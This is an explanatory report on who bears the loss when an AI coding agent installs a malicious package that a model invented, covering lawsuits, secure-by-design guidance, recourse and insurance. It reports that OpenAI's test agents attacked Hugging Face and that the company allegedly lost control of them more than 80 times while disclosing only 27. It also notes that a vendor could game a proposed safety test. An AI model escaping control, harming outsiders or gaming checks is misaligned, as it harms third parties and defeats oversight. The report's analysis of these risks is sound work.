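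The people in group (b) may struggle even to start a case. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that people suing for damages in federal court need a concrete injury, and that a risk of future harm isn't enough by itself. A leaked email address usually leads to nothing worse than spam. California's privacy law lets people claim roughly $100 to $800 each after some breaches without proving a loss, or at least $5 million for 50,000 people. But an email address counts only if it leaks with a password or something similar, and the law exempts most small companies.

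US courts generally won't let a seller disclaim product liability for injuries to consumers. They are more willing to enforce a disclaimer for damaged property, so they could well uphold the low cap in the hobbyist's contract, unlike EU courts.

### What the Federal Trade Commission does

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices against companies whose poor security harms consumers. Its biggest case over a vulnerable component involved Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In March 2017, the government warned of a critical flaw in Apache Struts, a free package for building websites. Equifax's security team told staff to fix it within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had, and attackers used the flaw to take data on about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC, another federal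 agency and the states, including at least $300 million for a fund to compensate victims.

In January 2022, the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to fix a similar flaw in Log4j, another free package. In both cases the maintainers had published a fix, so the failure was easy to describe. If a firm kept using node-serialize after an AI recommended it, the firm would be in much the same position. But a package that an attacker registered three days ago has no published warning to ignore, so the FTC would have to argue that installing unknown code without a check was itself unreasonable.

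The agency has less power to obtain money than the Equifax figure suggests. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended its main way of getting refunds for consumers. It has become more reluctant to hold AI companies responsible for what people do with their tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that could produce fake reviews, but withdrew that order in December 2025. The agency is more likely to pursue a vendor that makes false claims about its AI agent's security than one whose agent simply makes mistakes.

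### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. California avoids most of the obstacles a private plaintiff would face. It doesn't have to show that a model is a product, and no contract limits its claim.

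The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

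California wants the court to order the two defendants to stop the practices, remove the danger, return improperly obtained money, surrender their profits, and each pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts, the defendants would together owe $400,000. If each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement counts, they would owe $5 billion.

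OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The Straits Times also reports this defence in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Showing that the problem is hard to solve may help OpenAI, but the tugboat case suggests that it isn't a complete answer.

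The agents in this case belonged to OpenAI and were running in its own tests, so there is no careless customer to blame, unlike with the photo app. But California also argues that businesses shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and a court that agreed might be more open to the same argument about unsafe products. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court made paint companies pay to remove lead paint they had promoted decades earlier.

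A Florida case may do more to settle whether AI is a product. In June 2026, the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users. Its ten claims include two for product liability and two for negligence (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. The claims don't concern code, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a defective product would be hard to limit to harm from conversations.

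### Bills that would change the answer

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the photo firm as well as to the vendor and the model developer. All three can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the loss was unforeseeable.

California and New York have also passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models, but these concern catastrophes and give victims no new claim. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone much further by making a developer liable to outsiders when its AI did something that would be negligent if a person did it, however careful the developer had been. That rule would be well suited to cases where an agent installs an unknown package on a live system, but the bill didn't pass that year.

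Two federal bills from 2025 would shift AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. It would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with the companies that use their systems, which could make the €6,000 cap unenforceable. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals who use their AI, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. It targets fields such as medicine and law and probably wouldn't cover most programmers.

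Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Congress could also block the states from acting, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. For now, therefore, the rules are most likely to change at the state level.

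## What does secure-by-design guidance ask, and does it bind anyone?

Almost none of this guidance is binding, and most of it wasn't written with AI-invented packages in mind. It usually assigns the vetting of components to the firm that ships the software, here the photo firm. Courts, government buyers and customers can still give the guidance legal force, but the US government gave up its main way of doing so in January 2026.

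### The idea that software makers should carry the burden

Software makers have long sold products with security flaws and left customers to install the fixes. In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners from six other countries called for this to change (CISA, *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches*, 2023). *The US Government is Working Globally to Shift Cyber Duties* quotes the agencies' objection that customers had to apply patches "at their own expense". CISA compares the change it wants to car safety in the 1960s, when seatbelts and crumple zones saved more lives than better responses to crashes.

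The central principle is that makers should take ownership of their customers' security. In the photo-app case, that means the tool vendor should look after the photo firm's security, and the photo firm should look after the consumers'. The principle doesn't cover how a court should split a loss between the two companies.

In May 2024, CISA launched a public pledge based on these ideas, the *Secure by Design Pledge*, and hundreds of companies have signed it. Its seven goals are more use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, fewer flaws of common types, easier patching, a policy for receiving reports of flaws, accurate public records of flaws, and logs that help customers detect intrusions. Signers promise to make a good-faith effort over one year. The pledge covers business software, and companies may include consumer products. CISA doesn't enforce it or check whether signers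 do what they promised.

None of the seven goals concerns how a company chooses packages or what an AI suggests, so a vendor could meet them all and still sell an agent that installs any package name the model generates. The goal on logs would help after a breach if the logs showed whether the agent or a programmer had picked the malicious package.

The programme's leaders have since left CISA. Jack Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their departures that April, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind ‘Secure by Design’ resign* reports that CISA's acting director told reporters the agency remained committed to the principles. Lord and Zabierek started their own organisation in November 2026 in an attempt to take the work further, according to DiMolfetta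 (2026), *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. CISA still promotes secure design, but the pledge remains voluntary.

### The US plan to make software companies liable

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) went further than CISA's guidance. The Biden administration wanted Congress to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. It also wanted to stop companies with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract". Under this proposal, if a company built a volunteer's package into a commercial product, neither the volunteer nor end users would bear the loss.

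This plan would have helped the consumers more than the photo firm. The administration criticised companies that "integrate third-party software of unvetted or unknown provenance", which the photo firm did, although its agent did the integrating. The firm might have gained little against the tool vendor, because the €6,000 cap limits liability without fully disclaiming it.

Congress never passed such a law. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Messieh, 2024) notes that people have argued about software liability for decades. The Biden plan left many of the details open. One critic, in the R Street Institute's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official*, called the plan well-intentioned but warned that it could become a rigid, one-size-fits-all model.

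The Trump administration replaced the strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) mentions liability only once, promising to "address liability" in a sentence about reducing the burden of regulation, which could easily mean less liability for companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) concludes that the new strategy avoids any discussion of increased liability for US companies.

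### What the current documents ask of each party

#### NIST's framework and its AI supplement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of good practices for any organisation that produces software. Version 1.1, from 2022, recommends that producers acquire well-secured components, keep records of where they came from and verify that they meet the organisation's own requirements. The last practice leaves a gap, because the agent's package can't break a rule about new packages from unknown authors if the photo firm never wrote one.

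*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update that NIST planned to finish by 31 March 2026. It adds one practice on continuous improvement and one on reliable software updates, but neither is about choosing packages.

NIST's supplement for generative AI is more relevant because it covers the model developer, the tool vendor and the customer. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, expect these three to share responsibility and suggest a written agreement on who does what. They treat human-written and AI-written code the same because they assume that somebody will check all of it before use.

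That assumption fits a chat assistant better than an agent, which may install and run a package before anyone has looked at it. The supplement also doesn't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, and the photo-app breach began while an agent was operating. Booth and colleagues emphasise attacks on the AI itself, such as tampering with training data or model weights, whereas a slopsquatting attacker doesn't tamper with the model.

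#### The two UK codes

The UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025) is for companies that sell software to other organisations. It contains 14 principles, including one on assessing the risks of third-party components throughout development. It also asks vendors to give customers at least a year's notice before they stop supporting a product. The code makes a senior person at each vendor responsible for following it, so a programmer who trusted the agent wouldn't be the only person accountable.

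The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, mainly for companies that build or run AI systems. It doesn't mention invented packages, but two of its recommendations could apply to them. The first is that users should receive guidance on a system's limitations and likely failures. The second is that developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for. An approval prompt that shows only "npm install" and a plausible name arguably doesn't meet the second recommendation.

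#### Guidance for registries, programmers and application builders

*Principles for Package Repository Security*, published in 2024 by CISA and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, describes four levels of security maturity for registries, from almost no measures to advanced ones. Its recommendations include stronger login checks for publishers, protection against typosquatting and a way for users to report malicious packages. Churilov found that many invented names differ from a real name by a single character, so a registry that compares new names with existing ones would catch some invented names but miss those that don't resemble a real one.

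OpenSSF's *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* (2025) offers text that programmers can add to their assistant's standing instructions, telling it to prefer well-known packages and to avoid malicious or hallucinated ones. Adding the text is free, but a model may not be able to follow it if it can't detect that it has invented a package name. The guide also makes the user responsible for correcting a fault in someone else's product.

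OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, describes the whole slopsquatting attack under "misinformation" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. OWASP recommends human oversight and automatic checks of important outputs. Its December 2025 list for agents covers malicious components and unsafe code execution. The recommended protections include allowlists, pinned versions and scans for lookalike names.

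| Document | Mainly for | Invented names? | Malicious packages? | Main party left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA pledge | Makers of business software | No | No | Users |
| NIST framework | Software producers | No | Only through general checks on components | Registries |
| NIST AI supplement | Model developers, tool vendors and their customers | No | Mainly tampered models and data | Registries |
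| UK software code | Companies selling software to organisations | No | Only through general checks on components | Registries |
| UK AI code | Companies that build or run AI systems | No | Only through general supply-chain checks | Registries |
| CISA and OpenSSF principles | Registries | No, only typosquatting | Yes | Model developers and tool vendors |
| OpenSSF assistant guide | Programmers | Yes | Yes | Model developers and tool vendors |
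| OWASP list for language models | Application builders | Yes | Yes | Registries |
| OWASP list for agents | Agent builders | Not as a separate risk | Yes | Registries |

The most specific advice is for programmers and the companies that build tools on a model. None of these documents tells a model developer to measure how often its model outputs names of packages that don't exist, publish the result or keep the rate below some limit. Churilov measured the rate for five models, so a requirement to publish it would be practical.

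Model developers have been more willing to help fix flaws in real packages. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to fix and disclose flaws in important open-source software, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub among its members. If it works, models will recommend fewer vulnerable packages, but it doesn't address recommendations of packages that don't exist.

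### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, either side can use voluntary guidance to show what a careful company would have done. The consumers could cite NIST's supplement against the photo firm if the firm argued that nobody normally reviews AI-written code. They could also cite OWASP against the tool vendor, which would have difficulty arguing that the attack was unforeseeable when a standard industry list describes it step by step.

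The guidance has limits as evidence. Booth and colleagues call their supplement a starting point, "not a checklist", so a company that skipped one practice wasn't necessarily careless. A defendant can also point to the practices it followed, and a vendor that met every goal in CISA's pledge would look responsible to a jury even though none of those goals would have stopped the package.

### Government purchasing

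From 2022, the US government planned to make software suppliers sign a form about their security practices before federal agencies could use their products. The form drew on NIST's framework and covered the security of third-party components. The framework itself is voluntary, but a supplier that knowingly signed a false statement risked a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss plus penalties.

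The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process burdensome and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form and may require a supplier to provide a list of its software's components on request. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and set their own rules to match their risks. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules.

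Vought's memo makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of the software on the agency's network. This reverses the secure-by-design idea by putting the burden back on the buyer. A large agency may manage that burden, but its rules could differ from every other agency's, because the memo removed what Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) calls the government-wide mandate. An expert quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh in on the 2026 Cyber Strategy* (2026) called the decision "deeply concerning" at a time when attackers increasingly insert flaws into software themselves.

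The False Claims Act still applies to any promise a supplier makes. In 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies equipment with security weaknesses while misrepresenting its compliance with security standards. A coding-agent vendor that falsely told an agency it screened every package would run the same risk. Any money recovered would go to the government and any whistleblower, so it wouldn't help the photo firm or its customers.

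### Contracts and public promises

A private buyer can make guidance binding by putting it in a contract. CISA encourages this and, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), wants buyers to ask suppliers which types of flaw they have eliminated, whether they provide a list of components and whether security logs cost extra. A buyer of a coding agent would also need to ask how the agent handles newly published packages.

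A promise in the contract would save the buyer from having to prove negligence, but the liability cap would probably still apply. A bank with 5,000 programmers has the bargaining power to ask for a package check and a higher cap, but the photo firm will almost certainly get the standard terms.

False public statements about security can also create liability. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds, a software company whose updates hackers had used to spread malware. SolarWinds had stated on its website that it followed a NIST security framework and had strong password rules. In 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over the website statement. The SEC dropped the lawsuit in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The case concerned misleading investors, not compensating customers.

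Signing CISA's pledge is a weaker basis for such a claim, because a signer promises only to try. A false progress report would be easier to challenge. If a vendor reported that its agent logged every installation, and the photo firm found no logs after the breach, the firm or the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the vendor had deceived its customers. A vendor can avoid this risk by promising nothing, which is a problem for a programme that depends on public promises.

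### How European standards gain force

In the EU, a voluntary standard can be almost compulsory. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer may use another method but must then show that the method satisfies the law. Following the standard will usually be cheaper for a firm of ten people.

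ETSI, a European standards body, used the UK's AI code as the basis for a standard on the security of AI models and systems. That standard doesn't create a presumption of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act unless the Commission adopts it for that purpose. Even a harmonised standard would help with invented packages only if it included a check that catches them, such as one on a package's age and publisher.

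### Should following a standard protect a company from lawsuits?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a recognised standard. The 2023 strategy proposed one for companies that develop and maintain their software securely, based on practices like those in NIST's framework. The RISE Act would create a different kind for AI developers who publish information about their models.

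Some US states already have safe harbours for data breaches. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that follows a recognised security framework has a defence to certain negligence claims. Since September 2025, Texas has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages if they run a suitable security programme. Firms with fewer than 20 employees only have to meet simplified requirements, including password policies and staff training, neither of which would have stopped the photo firm's agent from installing the package.

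Critics of safe harbours worry about this kind of result, in which a company earns protection by producing documents. Vought made a similar complaint about the federal form. Lipner (2026), in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, replies that the form wasn't especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme already produces the necessary records as it works. Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, was more concerned that the form covered only part of NIST's framework. The reply is convincing for a large tool vendor but less so for the photo firm, which probably has no security programme and might well buy template policies.

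A better reply is to make the protection depend on results. Jim Dempsey, a legal scholar, proposed in 2024 that companies should always be liable for certain well-known, avoidable flaws, and that a safe harbour should cover only the harder ones. For coding agents, the safe harbour could also require a monthly test in which the vendor runs its agent on a private copy of a registry containing 200 harmless packages with names that models tend to invent. The vendor would keep its protection only if, for at least 190 of them, the agent stopped before installing the package. A vendor couldn't pass this test with paperwork, but it could train its agent to recognise the test packages unless the names changed each time.

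Even a well-designed safe harbour can leave victims uncompensated. If the photo firm and the vendor both qualified for full protection, the 2,000 consumers would bear the €100,000 loss themselves. A law could reduce this risk by blocking only punitive damages, as Texas does, or by leaving small consumer claims outside the safe harbour.

### Have the pledges changed anything?

Halfway through the pledge's first year, CISA's Jack Cable told reporters that it was already having "significant impacts", according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. But Cable was helping to run the programme, and six months is a short time to redesign software. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects companies' published reports on their own progress. The companies choose what to measure and CISA doesn't verify it, so the reports show at best that some signers did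 some of what they promised.

In a review published in August 2026, CISA found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws belong to "stubborn" types, which have been among the most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security concludes that years of voluntary pledges have "underdelivered". That may be right, but CISA didn't test that in its review, and the catalogue includes flaws in products from companies that never signed and in software written long before the pledge. A fair test would compare signers with similar non-signers before and after May 2024, but nobody seems to have published one.

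Improvements at package registries are just as hard to credit to the principles written for them. PyPI now requires everyone who publishes packages to use two-factor authentication, as the 2024 principles recommend for the most mature registries, but it announced that rule in May 2023, nine months before the principles came out.

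## Who ends up paying after the first claim?

The consumers who lost their photos would most likely sue the photo firm, but the firm may not bear the loss in the end. After paying them, it can try to recover part of the money from the tool vendor or claim on its insurance. The vendor's contract will usually block most of the claim against the vendor, so the firm depends much more on its insurance. Either way, the firm has to show what happened, and some of the records disappear within weeks.

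### Proving who chose the package

To bring a claim against the vendor, the firm needs evidence that the model produced the package name and that the agent installed the package. It also needs evidence of whether a person approved it. Several companies hold parts of this evidence.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The prompt, the model's answer and the agent's commands | User, sometimes also the tool vendor |
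| Prompt log | The exact text that went into and came out of the model | Model developer |
| Approval record | The agent's permission mode and any click on "approve" | User or tool vendor |
| Lockfile and project history | The exact version installed and when it entered the project | User |
| Process record | Which program started the installation | User or its security company |
| Upload record | Which account published the package, and when | Registry |

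The session transcript is the best evidence because it records everything in sequence, but it often isn't kept for long. In 2025, Claude Code stored transcripts on the user's own computer and deleted them after 30 days by default. OpenAI normally kept text sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, and some business customers had arranged for it to keep none. If nobody notices for two months that the keys were stolen, both copies may be gone.

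Cleaning up after a breach can also destroy the evidence. Cursor advised users of its backdoored extension to consider rebuilding their computers, which would erase any transcripts on them. The package wiped the hobbyist's computer, including the local copy of the transcripts. In the EU, the hobbyist can use the GDPR to request prompts linked to a personal account, if the vendor still has them. The photo firm has no such right, so it should copy its transcripts on the first day and ask the vendor and the developer in writing to preserve theirs. Courts can also order companies to preserve transcripts. In May 2025, a US judge hearing copyright claims by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted.

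A lockfile is the package manager's list of the versions it installed, usually with their fingerprints. If the registry has deleted the malware, a security company that kept a copy can use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the version installed. But the lockfile doesn't show whether a programmer or an agent ran the install command. The project's history shows whose account saved the change, and some agents add their own name, but programmers often save an agent's work under their own names.

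A process record fills this gap by listing which program started which. In the study that Schneier reported, the test packages identified Claude and Codex this way. Large companies often have security software that keeps such records, but a ten-person firm may not. npm also logs each command, but by default it keeps only the ten most recent logs, and a busy agent can replace those within an hour.

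An approval record proves that someone clicked, but not what they saw, so a vendor that relies on the click should also have to produce the text of the approval prompt.

#### Why asking the model again proves little

Without a transcript, the firm might give the model the same request again and see whether it produces the same made-up name. It may not, because a model normally generates text partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, tiny numerical differences between runs on a company's servers can change an answer. The agent's original answer also depended on the files and web pages it had read, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model since.

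In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, fewer than half of the invented names came back every time. If the model produces the photo-app name in 5% of attempts, the firm has a 36% chance of not seeing it in 20 attempts, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. So failing to reproduce the name is only weak evidence for the vendor. If the name does reappear, that shows the model tends to produce it, but a programmer could still have copied it from a website or a rival's tool.

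### Passing the loss on under EU law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable to the victim. Article 14 lets a company that has compensated the victim seek recourse against the others. To recover from the vendor, the photo firm has to show that the vendor was itself liable under the directive, which requires proof that the agent was defective. National law determines how the companies split the compensation. In Germany, the shares depend mainly on how much each company contributed to the damage.

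The firm could find its case against the vendor harder to prove than the consumers' case against the firm. The directive's rules on disclosing evidence and presuming a defect are for people claiming compensation for damage, and it isn't clear that they help a company seeking recourse. The firm might lose to the consumers because the court presumed a defect, then have to prove that defect itself to recover from the vendor.

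The attacker is probably anonymous, and the directive does not cover a volunteer who wrote a flawed package, so the remaining companies usually have to pay the attacker's and volunteer's shares of the cost.

#### The waiver for small software makers

Article 12 lets small software companies protect themselves from recourse by contract. A manufacturer that builds a company's defective software component into a product can't recover anything from that company if the company was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market and their contract waives the right to recourse. Under the EU's definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, including any partner and linked companies.

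Suppose a startup with 20 staff sells the photo firm a component for resizing images, and a defect in it erases the photos. If the firm has waived its right to recover money from the startup, it bears the whole €100,000 it pays the consumers. The consumers can still sue the startup directly, because the waiver binds only the firm.

The coding agent isn't a component of the photo app, so the waiver wouldn't apply between the firm and the tool vendor, whatever the vendor's size. But a small model developer could agree on a waiver with a tool vendor, because the model probably is a component of the agent.

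A contractual cap on recourse between two businesses is probably valid unless the law governing their contract forbids it. Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, and Article 15 forbids contractual limits only "in relation to the injured person". A manufacturer could still argue that if only small companies may have a waiver, large ones can't use contracts to escape recourse. That argument has some force, since the size limit would otherwise achieve little.

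### Loss (a) with and without the cap

Suppose the consumers' loss is €100,000 and a court holds both the photo firm and the tool vendor liable for it, assigning 70% of the responsibility to the firm. The vendor's contract caps the firm's claims against it at €6,000.

| Who pays first, and what happens next | Photo firm bears | Tool vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays, and there is no cap | €70,000 | €30,000 |
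| Firm pays, and the cap applies | €94,000 | €6,000 |
| Vendor pays and recovers the firm's share | €70,000 | €30,000 |
| Vendor pays, and the contract makes the firm reimburse it in full | €100,000 | Nothing |
| Vendor pays, and the firm is bankrupt | Nothing | €100,000 |

The cap limits the firm's claim against the vendor, but not the consumers' claims. The firm is therefore €24,000 better off if the consumers sue the vendor first, unless it has agreed to reimburse the vendor. But the consumers have no reason to sue the vendor first, because their case against the firm is much easier.

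The second row is also optimistic, because a cap normally applies to all of a customer's claims together. The firm could use up the €6,000 on its own €300,000 loss and then bear the full €100,000 of the consumers' compensation.

A vendor that pays only €6,000 can recover little from the model developer. If the developer were responsible for a third of the vendor's share, it would owe the vendor €2,000, compared with €10,000 without the cap.

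If the firm is bankrupt and the consumers can't prove that the agent was defective, they may get nothing. Article 8 of the directive allows but doesn't require governments to compensate such victims through a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money.

### Contribution in the United States

A US defendant that has paid more than its share can usually claim the excess from others liable for the same harm, a right called contribution. California has divided such losses according to fault since *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978). In Georgia, where each defendant normally pays only its own share, there is usually nothing to claim back.

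The photo firm would have to show that the vendor was liable to the consumers, not just that it had sold the firm a poor tool. The vendor could again raise all its defences against the consumers, including the argument that erased photos are a purely financial loss. New York's highest court went further in *Board of Education v. Sargent, Webster, Crenshaw & Folley* (1987), denying contribution where the only liability was for financial loss from a broken contract. Under that rule, the firm couldn't make the vendor contribute to the business customer's €100,000 claim.

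The vendor can also settle early. In California, a defendant that settles in good faith is free from contribution claims. If the vendor paid the consumers €10,000, the firm would owe the remaining €90,000 and could recover none of it from the vendor. The California Supreme Court held in *Tech-Bilt v. Woodward-Clyde* (1985) that the settlement amount must be reasonably related to the settling party's likely share of the liability. If the vendor's likely share was €30,000, the firm could object that €10,000 was too little.

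The vendor's liability cap may also limit contribution claims if the contract applies it to claims of every kind. US courts usually enforce these caps between businesses.

### Which insurance policy would pay?

Three common types of business insurance could be relevant to the photo firm.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Likely use in the photo-app case |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The firm's own costs after a security breach, and claims over exposed data | Losses (b) and (c), perhaps (a) |
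| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' claims that a technology product or service failed | Losses (a) and (d) |
| General liability | Injury, damage to property, and harms such as defamation | Probably none |

Cyber insurance looks like the best source of money. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists lost income, system recovery, investigations and legal costs among the losses these policies cover. Most policies require a security event, such as unauthorized access, and an attacker using stolen keys fits that description well. The insurer QBE told reporters that its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

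The firm would find it harder to claim on its cyber policy if its agent had erased the photos by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes an agent that deletes records using valid credentials. Because there is no intruder, the loss may not be covered. An attacker's involvement therefore makes it easier for the firm to claim on its insurance but harder to recover money from the vendor, which can blame the attacker for the loss.

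Technology errors and omissions insurance is for companies that provide technology to others. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, from the law firm Honigman, says it probably won't help a business that only uses someone else's AI tool. The photo firm sells an app, so it is in a better position than a bakery that used the same agent to build its own ordering system. Honigman also warns that these policies often exclude losses from AI hallucinations, so even a vendor that promises to cover a customer's claims may have no insurance to pay them.

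How the victims word their claim could decide which policy pays. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. If the business customer complains that the app failed, the errors and omissions policy may respond. If the customer complains that the firm installed AI-generated code without checking it, the insurer may look for an AI exclusion.

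General liability insurance would probably not cover the photos, whether or not AI was involved. The standard US policy covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data.

### The exclusions for generative AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many US insurers use. It introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. One of them, *Exclusion* (Insurance Services Office, 2025), removes cover under a product liability policy for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes models that create code, so a coding agent clearly falls within it. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces all three forms. The broadest excludes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, while the narrowest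 excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

These forms change little for the photo firm, because its general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid anyway. They could matter much more to a heater manufacturer. If its AI agent installed a malicious package and a heater burned someone as a result, an insurer could cite the words "arising out of" to refuse the claim, even though a criminal wrote the package.

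An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more dangerous for software firms because it is also written for errors and omissions policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes its main phrase, "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". If the photo firm's policy contained this exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay the business customer's claim just because the firm used a coding agent.

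It isn't clear how many policies contain AI exclusions. Phillips (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt them, but not all of those groups use them. A Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A lawyer quoted in the same article said no leading court case had yet settled how to interpret the exclusions.

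Sources disagree about whether insurers are excluding AI risks from cyber insurance. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that insurers are rapidly adding sweeping AI exclusions to cyber and other policies at renewal. Claims Journal found that insurers were mostly clarifying their existing wording, and Fenwick calls cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for AI risks. The second view seems better supported for now, since Claims Journal's reporters spoke to executives at several large insurers, but a firm still has to read its own policy.

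The photo firm should also check whether its policy has a lower limit for AI claims. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cyber cover might receive only $500,000 for an AI claim. Suppose the photo firm has €1 million of cover with a €10,000 deductible, and the policy applies to its own €300,000 loss and the consumers' €100,000. The insurer then pays €390,000. If the policy limits AI claims to a tenth of the total cover, the insurer pays at most €100,000 and the firm pays at least €300,000.

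The firm could lose its cover altogether if it misdescribed its security when applying. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. A firm takes the same risk if it tells its insurer that a person reviews every new package while its AI agent installs packages automatically.

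### New policies for AI agents

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the policy as a response to losses that fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies. An earlier Cowbell product with explicit AI cover offers up to $10 million, but it is designed for organisations with annual revenue of $250 million to $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026).

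Testudo, which launched in January 2026, covers an outsider's financial loss from mistakes in AI output. This seems close to loss (d), but Testudo targets medium-sized and large companies, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that it also won't insure developers and vendors of generative AI.

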